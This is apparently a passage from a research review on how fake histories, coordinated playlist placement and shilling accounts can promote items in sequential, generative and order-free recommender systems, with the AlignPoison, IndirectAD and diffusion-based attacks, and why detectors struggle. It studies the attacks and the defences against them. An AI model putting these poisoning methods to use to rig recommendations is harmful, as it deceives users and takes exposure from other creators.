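The first term is small if people's recent choices resemble their next ones, which favours learning only from the end. The second term reflects the shortage of data and shrinks as more places supply right answers. With nine items per sequence, using every place after the first cuts this term to about a third. The analysis assumes that items occur independently, so it describes how often each item should be a right answer but not which context it should follow.

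If Deezer trained on every run of consecutive songs, a 66-song playlist would yield 2,145 examples instead of 65. A target in 60th place would be the right answer in 59 of them (2.8%), and a target in third place in only two (0.1%). One of the 59 would have only the song just before the target as context, which would teach the model a direct link between the two. Under Deezer's actual procedure, each target would be the right answer in one of the 65 examples (1.5%). A collective could not choose the best place without knowing how the service builds its training data.

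### Unstable lists and promoted items

Overlap measures capture instability, which means that lists change in no chosen direction. When one particular item appears on more lists, that is promotion, which is measured by success and amplification. A large change in either instability or promotion can leave the other almost unchanged.

Betello (2024), in *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems*, gives an example of instability without promotion. He added fake users to the MovieLens and Foursquare training data, equal to between 1% and 20% of the original data. Some chose items at random, some favoured popular or unpopular items, and some watched films of only one genre. Accuracy for real users stayed fairly stable, but their recommendation lists changed a lot. About half of the recommended items stayed the same on MovieLens, and almost none did on Foursquare. Retraining alone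 could explain some of this change, given how much lists can vary between random seeds.

The fake users did little to shift recommendations towards the kinds of items they chose. On MovieLens 100K, popular items made up 5.73% of recommendations without fake users, 5.68% with fake users who favoured popular items, and 5.45% with fake users who favoured unpopular items. Unpopular items remained underrepresented in the last case. These fake users spread their choices over many items, so the experiment doesn't show what they could have done for a single target item.

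Conversely, some promotion would barely change overlap measures. The smallest DirLoF collective in the main comparison got its target onto 46 of 10,000 test lists. If each of those lists had 71 songs and only one song changed, its Jaccard similarity to the old list would be 70/72, or 0.97. The average over all 10,000 lists, with the others unchanged, would be 0.9999. In practice, ordinary differences between training runs would hide such a small change.

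Instability can't explain why DirLoF worked and fixed early places didn't. Random movements might occasionally lift the target onto a list, but over repeated runs they should do so about equally often for both placements.

Instability makes a promotion less reliable. If many songs have nearly equal scores around the cut-off, a small push can bring the target onto a list, but chance differences between training runs can also add or remove it. A musician's song that takes the last place on a listener's list after one model update may be gone after the next, even if no playlist has changed.

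## Recommenders that generate item codes: placing a product after a popular one

The sequential recommenders described so far score the items in a catalogue and show the K highest. A generative recommender instead generates a short code for the next item, piece by piece, and looks up the item with that code. Spotify uses one to help listeners discover podcasts, as D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify*.

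In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested whether fake histories could promote rarely chosen items in a recommender that generates item codes. In one dataset of Amazon products, they added fake histories that ended with a very popular product followed by the target. For real histories that ended with the popular product, the share of top-ten lists that included the target rose by 43.3 percentage points. It rose by 0.1 points when the same number of fake histories had random products before the target.

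### How an item gets its code

An item's code comes from its features, such as its title, description or sound. A neural network turns the features into an embedding, and a method called residual quantisation turns the embedding into a few whole numbers. Each number refers to an entry in a codebook, which is a list of reference embeddings. The first number identifies the entry nearest to the item's embedding. The method then subtracts that entry from the embedding, finds the nearest match for the remainder in a second codebook, and so on.

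Suppose an item is at (0.9, 0.4), and the first codebook contains (1, 0) as entry 1 and (0, 1) as entry 2. Entry 1 is nearer, so the code starts with 1, and subtracting that entry from the item leaves a remainder of (−0.1, 0.4). If the second codebook contains (0.3, 0) as entry 1 and (0, 0.5) as entry 2, entry 2 is nearer to this remainder and the code is 1-2. An item at (1.2, 0.1) would get the code 1-1, so the two items' codes start with the same number.

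*Semantic IDs for Music Recommendation* (2025) describes song codes made of four pieces, each from a codebook of 64 entries, which allows about 16.8 million codes. Songs by the same artist or in a similar genre may share their first pieces, and an extra number distinguishes songs whose four pieces all match. In the product data that Zhang and colleagues used, a digital angle gauge has the code 104-196-253 and a digital caliper has 104-186-66. Because these codes depend on features, not sales, an obscure product can share pieces with a bestseller.

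### A cut-off at every piece

The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of an item's code, based on the user's history and the pieces already generated. An item's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. To avoid scoring every code in the catalogue, the model uses beam search, which keeps only the few most likely partial codes after each piece.

Suppose the search keeps the two most probable beginnings, and the first piece is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the search drops 3. If the most likely second piece has a probability of 0.3 after 1 and 0.5 after 2, the best remaining items both have a probability of 0.15. The search can no longer find an item that starts with 3, even if its second piece has a probability of 0.9, which would give the item a probability of 0.18. An item therefore has to pass a cut-off at every piece, and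 whether it passes the early cut-offs depends partly on the items that share its beginning.

Beam search often drops rare items early. In *ReSID*, Zou, Xing and colleagues (2026) tracked the correct next items through a beam search that kept 20 partial codes at each step, with six pieces in a full code. They called an item rare if it had been the correct answer one to six times in training, and popular if at least twelve times. The search had dropped 62.5% of the rare items after two pieces. By the end, it had dropped 90.2% of the rare items and 58.7% of the popular ones.

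Services can change how often these models recommend rare items. Zou and colleagues lowered the scores of popular code pieces, favoured code beginnings that suited the user, and accepted items whose codes nearly matched the ones the model generated. In a live test on an e-commerce advertising platform in July 2026, rare items' share of exposure rose by 4.0%. They didn't test whether these changes also make it easier to promote a rare item with fake data.

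### What rare items gain from shared pieces

A product that has been the right answer in only three training examples may share the first piece of its code with products that have been the right answer in 3,000 examples in total. The model therefore has plenty of evidence about when to write that piece, and only the later pieces depend mainly on the product's own examples. Thirty more examples of the product would add 1% to the evidence for the first piece but raise the product's own count from 3 to 33.

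*IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial on item codes, reports that these codes improved recommendations for new items at Google, Kuaishou and Meta, where ranking models used them as input. The codes also help new items in generative recommenders, but only slightly. *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared SASRec with TIGER, an early generative recommender, on histories of short-video viewing. When the correct video was new, TIGER put it in the top ten in 0.43% of cases and SASRec in 0.07%. For videos that appeared in the training data, both models' rates were above 8%.

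The model has most trouble with the end of the code. In *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave TIGER the first two correct pieces and had it generate the rest. On one dataset from the Chinese social network Weibo, this raised the share of correct codes from 12% to 75% for items in the training data, but only from 0.003% to 1.5% for new ones. Even with the correct first pieces, the model can rarely complete a code it hasn't been trained to generate. A few fake histories that end with the target would train the model on those last pieces, although Peng and colleagues did not test this.

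### What rare items lose

Shared pieces also create competition. When a rare item's code starts the same way as a popular item's, the model has to choose between them at the first piece that differs, and training has favoured the popular item's piece far more often. *Echoes in Filter Bubble* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this bias multiplies. If the model favours the popular piece twice as strongly as the data justify at each of three pieces, the rare item's chances relative to its popular competitors fall to an eighth of what they should be.

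In three generative recommenders that Yin and colleagues tested, the most popular 20% of items filled more than 97% of the places on recommendation lists. Enlarging one model from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters didn't reduce the bias. *CRAB* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller difference between MiniOneRec, whose design *AlignPoison* follows, and SASRec. MiniOneRec recommended popular items 6.7% more often than SASRec and unpopular items 3.8% less often.

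Sharing code pieces among items might also protect a model against a planted link between two items. A generative recommender learns such a link through pieces that many other items use, so the link may be less distinct than in a model with a separate embedding for each item. *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of model on steps from one item to the next. On sports products, the generative model TIGER had an NDCG 41% lower than SASRec's for steps seen in training, but 40% higher for new steps that the models could infer from others. Smaller codebooks, which make items share more pieces, improved TIGER by 10.2% on new steps but made it 7.6% worse on familiar ones.

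But this protection isn't dependable. TIGER did better than SASRec even on familiar steps for office products (0.272 against 0.241), and came close for industrial and scientific products (0.235 against 0.245). Zhang and colleagues ran their poisoning experiments on older data from these two categories.

### The AlignPoison experiment

The third dataset was MicroLens, which contains short-video viewing histories. Excluding users and items with fewer than five interactions, the Amazon data contained 7,694 users, 3,686 items and 45,324 interactions. The Amazon catalogue is far smaller than that of the Spotify playlists.

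In this experiment, the attacker adds fake histories without changing those of real users. Each target comes from the least popular 20% of items and has its own anchor (the paper calls it a trigger), chosen from the 20 most popular items. The fake histories make up 0.5% or 1% of all training histories, split among the targets.

To measure success, Zhang and colleagues took real test histories that contained an anchor and cut them off right after it. They gave these shortened histories to a clean model and to a poisoned model, which was trained with the fake histories. If the clean model recommends the target after 2 of 100 such histories and the poisoned model after 45, the gain is 43 percentage points. This figure excludes histories that don't end with the anchor.

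The first experiment compared fake histories with and without the anchor just before the target. The items before that point were random in both cases, and the fake histories made up 1% of the training data.

| Dataset | Gain without the anchor, top ten | Gain with the anchor, top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 0.1 | 43.3 |
| Office | 0.0 | 33.5 |
| MicroLens | 1.3 | 9.8 |

Both versions add the target to the same number of histories, so the target's training frequency can't explain the difference. The test design partly explains it. The test only measures what each model recommends after the anchor, and one model was trained on histories where the target follows the anchor, while the other usually wasn't. The random histories might have led the other model to recommend the target after other items, which the test didn't measure. The experiment shows that making a rare item more frequent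 in training barely helps it in a context where it hasn't appeared, but a few examples in that context can help it a lot.

In one test history, a customer had chosen cutting oil, the digital angle gauge and the digital caliper, which was the anchor. The target, a metal clamp with the code 193-239-110, was not among the clean model's 50 suggestions, but the poisoned model ranked it first. The clamp's code shares no piece with the caliper's, so the planted link didn't depend on similar codes.

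### The items before the anchor

Zhang and colleagues also found that the fake histories were more effective when the items before the anchor were more common, and when those items more strongly led the clean model to recommend the anchor.

A fake history's usefulness depends partly on how often real histories look like it. This frequency is the probability that a user has just chosen the preceding items, multiplied by the probability that the anchor comes next. Suppose one pair of items occurs in 2% of histories and the anchor follows it 10% of the time. The full sequence then occurs in 0.2% of histories. A second pair leads to the anchor half the time but occurs in only 0.1% of histories, so its full sequence occurs in 0.05%. By this measure, the first pair is more useful, although the anchor is less likely to follow it.

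The table shows the percentage-point gains in top-ten lists for five ways of choosing the preceding items. The anchor and the target come last in every case. Zhang and colleagues adapted DDSP, an earlier attack on sequential recommenders.

| Items before the anchor | Industrial, 0.5% | Industrial, 1% | Office, 0.5% | Office, 1% | MicroLens, 0.5% | MicroLens, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.9 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.5 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
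| Very popular | 22.7 | 24.0 | 11.5 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| Often found with the target | 16.0 | 24.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| DDSP | 20.5 | 43.9 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| Common and leading to the anchor (AlignPoison) | 36.7 | 52.4 | 21.5 | 33.9 | 23.2 | 23.0 |

AlignPoison had the largest gain in every column, but its advantage over random items varied. At 1% on Office the advantage was only 0.4 points, while on MicroLens AlignPoison's gain was more than double that of random items. Much of the gain was at the top of the list. At 1% on Industrial, the target gained 42.9 points in the top three and 52.9 in the top 50.

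Zhang and colleagues also tested the two properties separately on Office, counting only the top three places. Popular items gave a gain of 4.8 points, items that led to the anchor gave 11.2, and items with both properties gave 16.6. Random items had given 10.0 in the same setting. Popularity alone was therefore worse than random choice, and a strong link to the anchor was only slightly better, so most of the improvement over random choice came from combining the two.

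Popular items may do badly on their own because they don't make the anchor more likely. A simpler reason could also be that the anchors are among the most popular items, so a fake history full of popular items may contain other targets' anchors and confuse the links between anchors and targets. AlignPoison left all anchors and targets out of the preceding items, which may account for part of its lead over using popular items.

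Choosing two items to precede the anchor worked better than choosing one, but a third added little. At 0.5%, the gain in MicroLens top-ten lists was 17.5 points with one chosen item, 23.2 with two and 23.6 with three. This fits the evidence that sequential recommenders rely most on the latest items in a history.

### When more fake histories did less

Doubling the number of fake histories from 0.5% to 1% didn't always help. On MicroLens, the gain with random items before the anchor fell from 11.3 points to 9.8, and the other three comparison methods also did worse. On Office, the gain with very popular items fell by more than half. AlignPoison's gain on MicroLens stayed about the same.

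Zhang and colleagues don't explain these drops, and some may be due to chance. They don't report how much results varied between training runs, and this variation was large in the Deezer experiments. The tests may also have been small. For two of the methods on Industrial, those using very popular items and items often found with the target, every published gain is a multiple of 1/75 after rounding, which suggests a test set of about 75 histories. A rate of 24% would then have a standard error of about five points. These two methods also have identical gains at 1% for all five list lengths. The difference between fake histories with and without the anchor is much too big to be due to chance, but the order of the weaker methods is uncertain.

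The effect on other recommendations is also hard to judge. For histories that don't end with an anchor, the share of top-ten lists with the right answer went from 0.08 to 0.09 on Industrial and from 0.13 to 0.12 on Office when fake histories made up 1% of the data. On MicroLens it fell from 0.06 to 0.05, and to 0.04 with the smaller share of fake histories. The fall from 0.06 to 0.04 is a loss of a third, though Zhang and colleagues call the drop minor. Because the figures are rounded to two decimals, the true loss could be between about a fifth and almost a half.

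### Reach and competition

In the Deezer experiments, the target had little competition for the place after DirLoF's rare anchors, but listeners hardly ever reached those anchors. Many users reach a popular anchor, so the target can gain exposure even if the model recommends it nowhere else, but it must compete with the many other items that already follow that anchor.

That competition was weaker in *AlignPoison* than it would be after a major hit, because each MicroLens anchor occurs only about 300 to 500 times in the training data. If fake histories equal to 1% of the roughly 38,000 training interactions were split among 20 targets, each target would get about 19. The target would then follow an anchor with 400 other occurrences in about 4.5% of cases. In the Spotify data, a collective with 0.1% of playlists would get only a 0.1% share after a song in 40,000 playlists. A single insertion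 would reach 4.5% if the anchor occurred in about 22 playlists, but such a song is not a hit. The results therefore don't show that a few fake accounts could capture the place after a major hit on a large service.

The gains also can't be compared directly with Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's measure of success, which counts the target's appearances after all kinds of playlists. The overall gain is the gain after the anchor multiplied by the share of histories that end with the anchor, plus any gain after other histories. If 1% of histories end with the anchor, a gain of 43.3 points after it adds 0.43 points overall, or about 43 lists in 10,000. Zhang and colleagues set aside histories without the anchor to measure exposure there, but they don't report the results.

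A rough estimate of amplification is still possible for MicroLens. If 1% of histories end with a given anchor, AlignPoison's gain of 23.0 points puts the target on about 23 more lists in 10,000. With 20 targets, each appears in 0.05% of the training histories, so the amplification is about 4.6. With half as many fake histories and nearly the same gain, it is about 9.3. DirLoF averaged 22.8 for collectives with 0.02% of playlists and 16.4 for those with 0.1%, but its lists had 71 places on average instead of ten. The MicroLens estimate would be lower with fewer than 20 targets and higher if the targets also gained places after other items. It suggests that a gain of 23 points in one context and a gain of a fraction of a point across all playlists can reflect similar amplification.

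Neither experiment shows what the target's own rarity contributes. On MicroLens, the targets occur only one to five times in the original training data, but Zhang and colleagues never repeat the test with more popular targets. Like the Deezer experiments, theirs tests placement. They don't vary the popularity of the anchor either, so it remains unknown whether a rare anchor would work in a generative recommender. Such a test could use the Million Playlist Dataset, on which *FusID* (2026) trains a generative recommender, though only with the 537,042 songs that have complete tags, metadata, lyrics and audio features.

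## Recommenders that ignore order: where rare items are harder to promote

A recommender that ignores order learns only from a table of which items each user has chosen, like the one behind Deezer's starting embeddings, so moving a target item T to a different position can't promote it. But if T often appears in the same histories as another item, the model learns that the two appeal to the same people and may recommend T to others who have chosen that item.

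A common measure of such a link is the number of users who chose both items, divided by the square root of the product of the two items' user counts. Suppose 100 users have chosen an anchor, four have chosen T, and nobody has chosen both. Five new accounts that choose both raise the measure from 0 to 5/√(105 × 9), or 0.16. If 400 users had already chosen T, the same five accounts would raise it only to 5/√(105 × 405), or 0.02. By this measure, a rare target is much easier than a popular one to link to an anchor.

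But a strong link to one item doesn't guarantee a place on anyone's list. Many models that ignore order, like the factorisation at Deezer, penalise large embeddings, which keeps scores low for items with little data. In a simplified version, each item has a single score v. The n users who chose the item pull v towards 1, and a penalty of strength λ pulls it towards 0. Minimising n(1 − v)² + λv² gives v = n / (n + λ). The table shows how five more users affect three items if λ is 10 and the cut-off is 0.897.

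| Users before | Score before | Score after | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.500 | No |
| 85 | 0.895 | 0.900 | Yes, for the first time |
| 500 | 0.980 | 0.981 | Yes, as before |

The rarest item's score rises by far the most, but the item gains no exposure. Whether rare items are easy to promote therefore depends on how the model handles sparse data and on whether success is measured by score or exposure.

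### Early experiments with fake ratings

The first experiments used ratings rather than plays. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) used about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of the film site MovieLens. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, who gave the highest rating to 22 target films and ordinary-looking ratings to every other film. The target films had between 0 and 2,654 real ratings.

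One of the two recommenders tested predicts a user's rating of a film from the ratings of up to 20 similar users, and the other predicts it from the user's own ratings of up to 20 similar films. Success was measured as the average number of target films in a user's top 40. The cutoff was 40 because half of all recommendation searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films.

With the user-based recommender, that number was 0.57 before the attack. A hundred fake users whose ratings followed each film's average raised it by 1,918%, to about 11.5 of the 22 films. With the item-based recommender, the same fake users raised it only from 0.24 to about 0.5. A hundred accounts are 1.3% of the user base, but each one rated the whole catalogue, so they added about 340,000 ratings to the million real ones.

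Lam and Riedl expected films with few ratings to be the easiest to move. *Properties of shilling*, a university lecture slide, lists this as a property of user-based recommenders, though without figures. The prediction formula shows why it should hold. It starts with the user's average rating and adds the weighted average of how far the neighbours' ratings for the film lie above their own average ratings. If a film has seven real ratings, at most seven of the 20 neighbours can be real. Fake users who resemble the user closely enough to count will fill the other 13 places. A film with 2,654 ratings has plenty of real candidates for all 20.

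If no real user has rated a film, all the neighbours used to predict its rating are fake. These fake users give the film a 5, while their ratings average about 3.6, so the prediction is about 1.4 above the real user's own average. For a user who also averages 3.6, that is a perfect 5. A film with no real ratings can reach the top of the recommendations because this recommender has no penalty to pull predictions based on little data back towards an ordinary value.

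Plain averages have the same weakness. If an item averages 2 stars, one 5-star review raises the average to 3 if the item had two earlier reviews, but only to 2.27 if it had ten. *Hijacking online reviews* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) simulates a site with 50 items where later reviewers prefer items with high averages. A single dishonest reviewer gave the worst item the top mark and the best item the bottom mark. The worst item climbed many places when no item had earlier reviews, and the added error in the site's ratings was close to negligible once each item had five or ten earlier reviews. The simulation contains no trained recommender, so it supports the point about averages but not the one about embeddings.

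Data about the user can also limit manipulation. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved a bound for a class of recommenders whose predictions are a weighted mix of what the honest data imply and what the manipulated data imply:

Distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r))

Here r is the share of the data that comes from manipulators, and n is the number of products the user receiving recommendations has already rated. Each new rating makes it clearer whether honest or manipulated data describe the user better, so the weight on the manipulated data shrinks. For simple like-or-dislike predictions, accuracy falls by at most the square root of half the distortion. If manipulators supply 10% of the data and the user has rated 21 products, the distortion is at most 0.005, and accuracy falls by at most five percentage points, for example from 80% to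 75%.

This bound limits the average distortion over all the products a user rates, so it provides little assurance about a single rare item. Someone who promotes one product in a thousand could cause a large distortion for that product while hardly changing the average. Yan and Van Roy also show that the bound doesn't generally hold for nearest-neighbour recommenders like the ones that Lam and Riedl tested.

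### Ten accounts and a more promising book

Later experiments tested whether far fewer fake accounts could promote an item in models that learn embeddings or similar compressed representations. *IndirectAD* uses three models that ignore order: WRMF, which is a form of matrix factorisation, and ItemAE and Mult-VAE, which are autoencoders. Autoencoders are neural networks that compress a record of choices into a few numbers and reconstruct the record from them.

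The attack relies on co-occurrence, using fake accounts that choose both the target and an anchor item that the intended audience is more likely to accept. As the anchor's scores rise, the target's rise too, because the model has learned that the same people choose both. The attacker looks for the anchor that is easiest to push further, which need not be a bestseller. In one test on Amazon book data, though, restricting the choice to the 50 most popular books made little difference. The target reached 0.33% of top-20 lists, compared with 0.36% when any of the 20,679 books could be the anchor.

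The budgets were 0.1% and 0.05% of users, or ten and five accounts on the book data. The researchers calculated these percentages from the half of the data that the attacker could see, so ten accounts were only about 0.046% of all 21,965 users.

To test how a target's popularity affects promotion, the researchers divided the books by popularity into the top 5%, the next 20%, the next 25%, and the bottom half. They tried to promote books from each group to a random third of readers. The table shows the share of top-20 lists that included the target before and after promotion with ten fake accounts, with gains in percentage points.

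| Target's popularity | WRMF before | WRMF after | WRMF gain | ItemAE gain | Mult-VAE gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 0.67% | 0.97% | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Next 20% | 0% | 0.40% | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Next 25% | 0% | 0.09% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Bottom half | 0% | 0.15% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

In all three models, books in the most popular quarter gained more than other books. With WRMF, a book in the top 5% gained twice as many places as one in the bottom half, even though the ten accounts changed the rarer book's data far more. The researchers removed books with fewer than five interactions, and the average book had about eight, so a book in the bottom half had roughly five to eleven. Ten more choices roughly doubled or tripled how often it appeared in the training data, but it was still on only one or two lists in a thousand.

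More popular books didn't always gain more, however. With WRMF and Mult-VAE, the largest gains went to the second group, whose books had been on almost no lists before. A plausible reason is that these books were already close to the cut-off, so a modest push was enough to get them onto lists, as with the item that had 85 users in the simplified example. *IndirectAD* gives a different reason for irregular results, which is that a book's popularity among all readers may not match its appeal to the readers the attacker wants to reach.

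These rates are all tiny and are based on small counts. Nearly every figure is a multiple of about 0.0039%, which suggests around 25,600 tested lists. If so, the gain with WRMF is 38 lists for the rarest books and 23 for the slightly less rare group, too few to conclude that the rarest books are easier to promote. The study's best-known result is 1.14% of lists, compared with none for an older attack that promoted the target directly. That result comes from readers with similar tastes and appears to represent 12 lists out of 1,050.

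With five fake accounts, some gains are too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers trained models without fake accounts twice, once for each budget, and ItemAE recommended the most popular targets on 0.54% of lists in one case and 0.64% in the other. Adding five fake accounts raised the rate from 0.64% to 0.71%, a smaller change than the difference between the two unattacked models. With WRMF, five accounts got a book from the second group onto 0.012% of lists, or about three in 25,600. The same budget had a much larger effect on Mult-VAE, raising its rate from 0.008% to 0.33%.

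WRMF's gains look less weak when divided by the true share of fake accounts, which gives an amplification of about 6.6 for the most popular books, 8.8 for the next group, 2.0 for the third and 3.3 for the bottom half. DirLoF reached 22.8 in the Deezer model with a similarly small share of playlists, but its lists were more than three times as long.

The gains were also very uneven across readers. In the test with the restricted choice of anchors, the attack put the target book on a few readers' lists but left it near the bottom for almost everyone else, and its average rank afterward was still about 20,340th out of 20,679.

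### Fake users from a diffusion model

Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found rare items harder to promote, using larger attacks. In *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, they generated fake users with a diffusion model, the kind of network that produces images by gradually removing noise. Their model produces an embedding for each fake user, and a further step turns it into a list of items that includes the targets. They added one fake user for every 100 real ones, and each attack promoted five items.

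Qiao and colleagues call promoting unpopular items "inherently more challenging" because few interactions connect them to anything else. They tested five models that ignore order on two sets of MovieLens ratings and on data from Douban, a Chinese review site. The table shows the five models' lowest and highest hit rates for unpopular targets in top-50 lists, and the range of gains in percentage points.

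| Data | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 0.57–3.43% | 2.06–3.89% | 0.24–1.49 |
| MovieLens 1M | 0.01–0.05% | 0.30–0.83% | 0.28–0.79 |
| Douban | 0–0.02% | 0.29–2.12% | 0.28–2.11 |

For popular targets, the rate after the attack was 16.7% on MovieLens 100K and 10.1% on MovieLens 1M. The study gives no rates from before the attack, so these far higher figures don't show that popular items were easier to promote. Two older attacks ended at 16.4% and 16.2% on MovieLens 100K, and at 10.0% and 9.4% on MovieLens 1M. Three quite different methods would probably finish this close together if the popular items already had most of this exposure before the attack.

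The absolute rates also call for caution. On MovieLens 1M, the NDCG for the targets is higher than the hit rate for all five models. This is impossible if a hit is any list with at least one target, as the study defines it, so the researchers must have calculated the hit rate some other way.

### Percentage points and multiples

Studies that describe rare items as easy to promote often use a different measure from studies that describe them as hard to promote. An item that starts with almost no exposure can multiply that exposure and still reach hardly anyone. The table compares four results from the two studies.

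| Target and model | Before | After | Gain in points | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book in the top 5%, WRMF | 0.67% | 0.97% | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| Book in the bottom half, WRMF | 0% | 0.15% | 0.15 | undefined |
| Unpopular films, MovieLens 1M, LightGCN | 0.02% | 0.30% | 0.28 | 15 |
| Unpopular films, MovieLens 100K, LightCCF | 3.43% | 3.67% | 0.24 | 1.07 |

The last two rows show almost the same gain in points, but one is a fifteenfold increase and the other a 7% increase. A book that starts at zero has a larger relative increase than any bestseller as soon as it appears on one list. The book that started at zero here gained half as many points as the book in the top 5%.

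Percentage points are the better measure for someone who wants an item to reach more people, since they convert directly into the number of lists it appears in. Multiples can be useful to a service that looks for sudden changes, because a rare item that goes from one list to fifteen stands out more than a popular item that also gains fourteen. Comparisons between attacks can also be given either way. Qiao and colleagues report that their method beat the best rival by 113% for one model on MovieLens 1M, where the results were 0.83% and 0.39%, a difference of 0.44 percentage points.

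The choice of measure explains only part of the disagreement. In Lam and Riedl's user-based recommender, a film without ratings can rise to the top of a list in absolute terms, whereas a model that penalises large embeddings makes such an item harder to promote. The results on books and films don't contradict the Deezer experiments, which exploited the rarity of the songs before the target, not of the target.

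### Readers who boost a niche book together

Real readers can use co-occurrence too. In *User Altruism in Recommendation Systems*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) give the mathematics behind their claim that a majority can help a minority without harming itself. Their platform uses singular value decomposition to find patterns in its table of ratings and measure the strength of each. It keeps only patterns stronger than a tolerance t and recommends each user's highest-scoring item in the simplified table.

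Suppose four popular books each have 40 readers, who rate that book 5 and nothing else. Nine other readers rate a niche book 5. The strength of each pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is √(40 × 25) = 31.6 for a popular book and √(9 × 25) = 15 for the niche one. If the cutoff t is 20, the platform drops the niche pattern and recommends popular books to all nine readers.

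Now ten readers of each popular book also give the niche book a 4. The weakest of the five patterns has a strength of about 23, so the platform keeps them all. It recommends the niche book to the nine readers and still recommends the 40 participants their own favourites, because a rating of 5 outranks a 4. If the participants had rated the niche book 2, the weakest pattern would have had a strength of 18 and the platform would have dropped that pattern.

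The campaign would also fail if all 40 participants were readers of the same popular book. Their ratings would tie the niche book so closely to the popular one that the weakest pattern would have a strength of about 11. The platform would then merge the two books' audiences and recommend the popular book to the nine niche readers. The result therefore depends on which other books the participants choose as well as on how many participants there are.

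Fedorova and colleagues express this as a condition that guarantees success:

t² < min(σ², mη² + q) − η × √k × A

Here σ is the strength of the weakest majority pattern, m is the number of participants, η is the rating they give the niche book, and q is the sum of the squared ratings that the niche book's real readers give it. There are k popular books, and A is the largest total rating that the participants give to any one popular book. In the example with ten participants per book, the right side is 865 − 4 × 2 × 50 = 465, which exceeds t² = 400. If all 40 participants come from one readership, A rises from 50 to 200 and the right side becomes negative.

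In addition, η must be lower than every majority user's rating of their favourite, and the niche book's readers must like nothing else. Other minorities still get popular items they don't want. Because nobody loses, *Altruistic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2025) argues that even slight concern for others is reason enough to take part.

Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on whole genres, using a table of how many books of each genre each Goodreads user had reviewed. They had a third or half of the readers of romance, the most popular genre, review extra books from a less popular one, such as children's books, comics or non-fiction. They measured welfare by how much each user liked the genre that the platform recommended. Total welfare rose by 8% to 10%, the welfare of some minority groups rose as much as fifteenfold, and no group fared much worse.

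The fifteenfold figure is again a multiple of a small starting value, and the minority groups were small. When half of the romance readers took part, readers of the genre they were promoting gained little, while other minority groups gained more. When only a third took part, all the minority groups gained.

These campaigns were large, and they worked only if the platform's tolerance, t, fell within a certain range. When half of the romance readers boosted non-fiction, that range was 4,948 to 5,797. When a third of them boosted children's books, it was 4,948 to 4,976, which is less than 1% wide. Fedorova and colleagues concede that a real platform may not simplify its data in this way.

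## Detecting and blunting small placements, and what happens when groups compete

The readers in these simulated campaigns are real customers reviewing real books, so a service that looked for fake accounts would find none. Members of the playlist collectives also have ordinary accounts, and each adds one song. A service could see that hundreds of people have added the same song to their playlists, but that also happens with every successful new release.

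### What a service could see

The songs around the target are a clearer sign of coordination. Suppose a collective with 10,000 playlists uses InClust, and its most popular song occurs in 4% of them. The target then comes directly before that song in 400 playlists. If the members had placed the target at random in playlists of 66 songs, this would have happened about six times. A service could notice the difference by counting how often two songs appear next to each other.

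DirLoF leaves no such repeated pair, since nearly every member uses a different anchor, but the target follows rare songs unusually often. Tracks that occur only once fill 1.7% of playlist entries, so a song in 200 playlists would normally follow one of them three or four times. If half of a DirLoF collective's 200 playlists contained such a track, the target would follow one about 100 times. However, when fans of an obscure band put its new single after its older songs, the single also follows rare tracks. A service that penalised this pattern would mostly hurt the musicians who are already hardest to discover.

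Another check is to look for songs that the trained model recommends far more often than other songs that appear equally often in the training data, as happened with the Deezer target. From such a comparison, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner conclude that nobody seems to have been using similar strategies when Spotify collected the playlists. A service could repeat the comparison after every model update, though this wouldn't distinguish a campaign from a new song that happens to suit many playlists. The service also has little reason to do so, since its recommendations barely get worse and it is other artists who lose places.

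Edit logs might help more. Streaming apps usually add a new song at the end of a playlist, so a member who wants it elsewhere has to move it. A service could use the logs to train on songs in the order people added them, which would turn every placement into one at the end, a position that had little effect in the Deezer experiments. Listeners who arrange their playlists with care would lose out, because the model would no longer learn from the arrangement. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner did not test this reordering, so its effect is an inference.

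### Detectors built for fake histories

Detectors have done badly at catching fake histories, even though these should be easier to catch because the whole account exists for the attack. Zhang and colleagues tried a fraud detector that starts from a few suspicious users and spreads suspicion to others through the items they share. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of real users, it flagged between 0% and 1.2% of the fake ones, no better than picking accounts at random. On a service with 99,000 real users and 1,000 fake ones, it would flag 990 real users and at most 12 fake ones.

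They also tried to detect fake histories by measuring how unusual each history looked inside the model. The usual measure of such a detector is its AUC, the chance that a random fake history looks more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. This detector scored between 0.64 and 0.71 on the *AlignPoison* histories and between 0.88 and 0.94 on those from a cruder attack.

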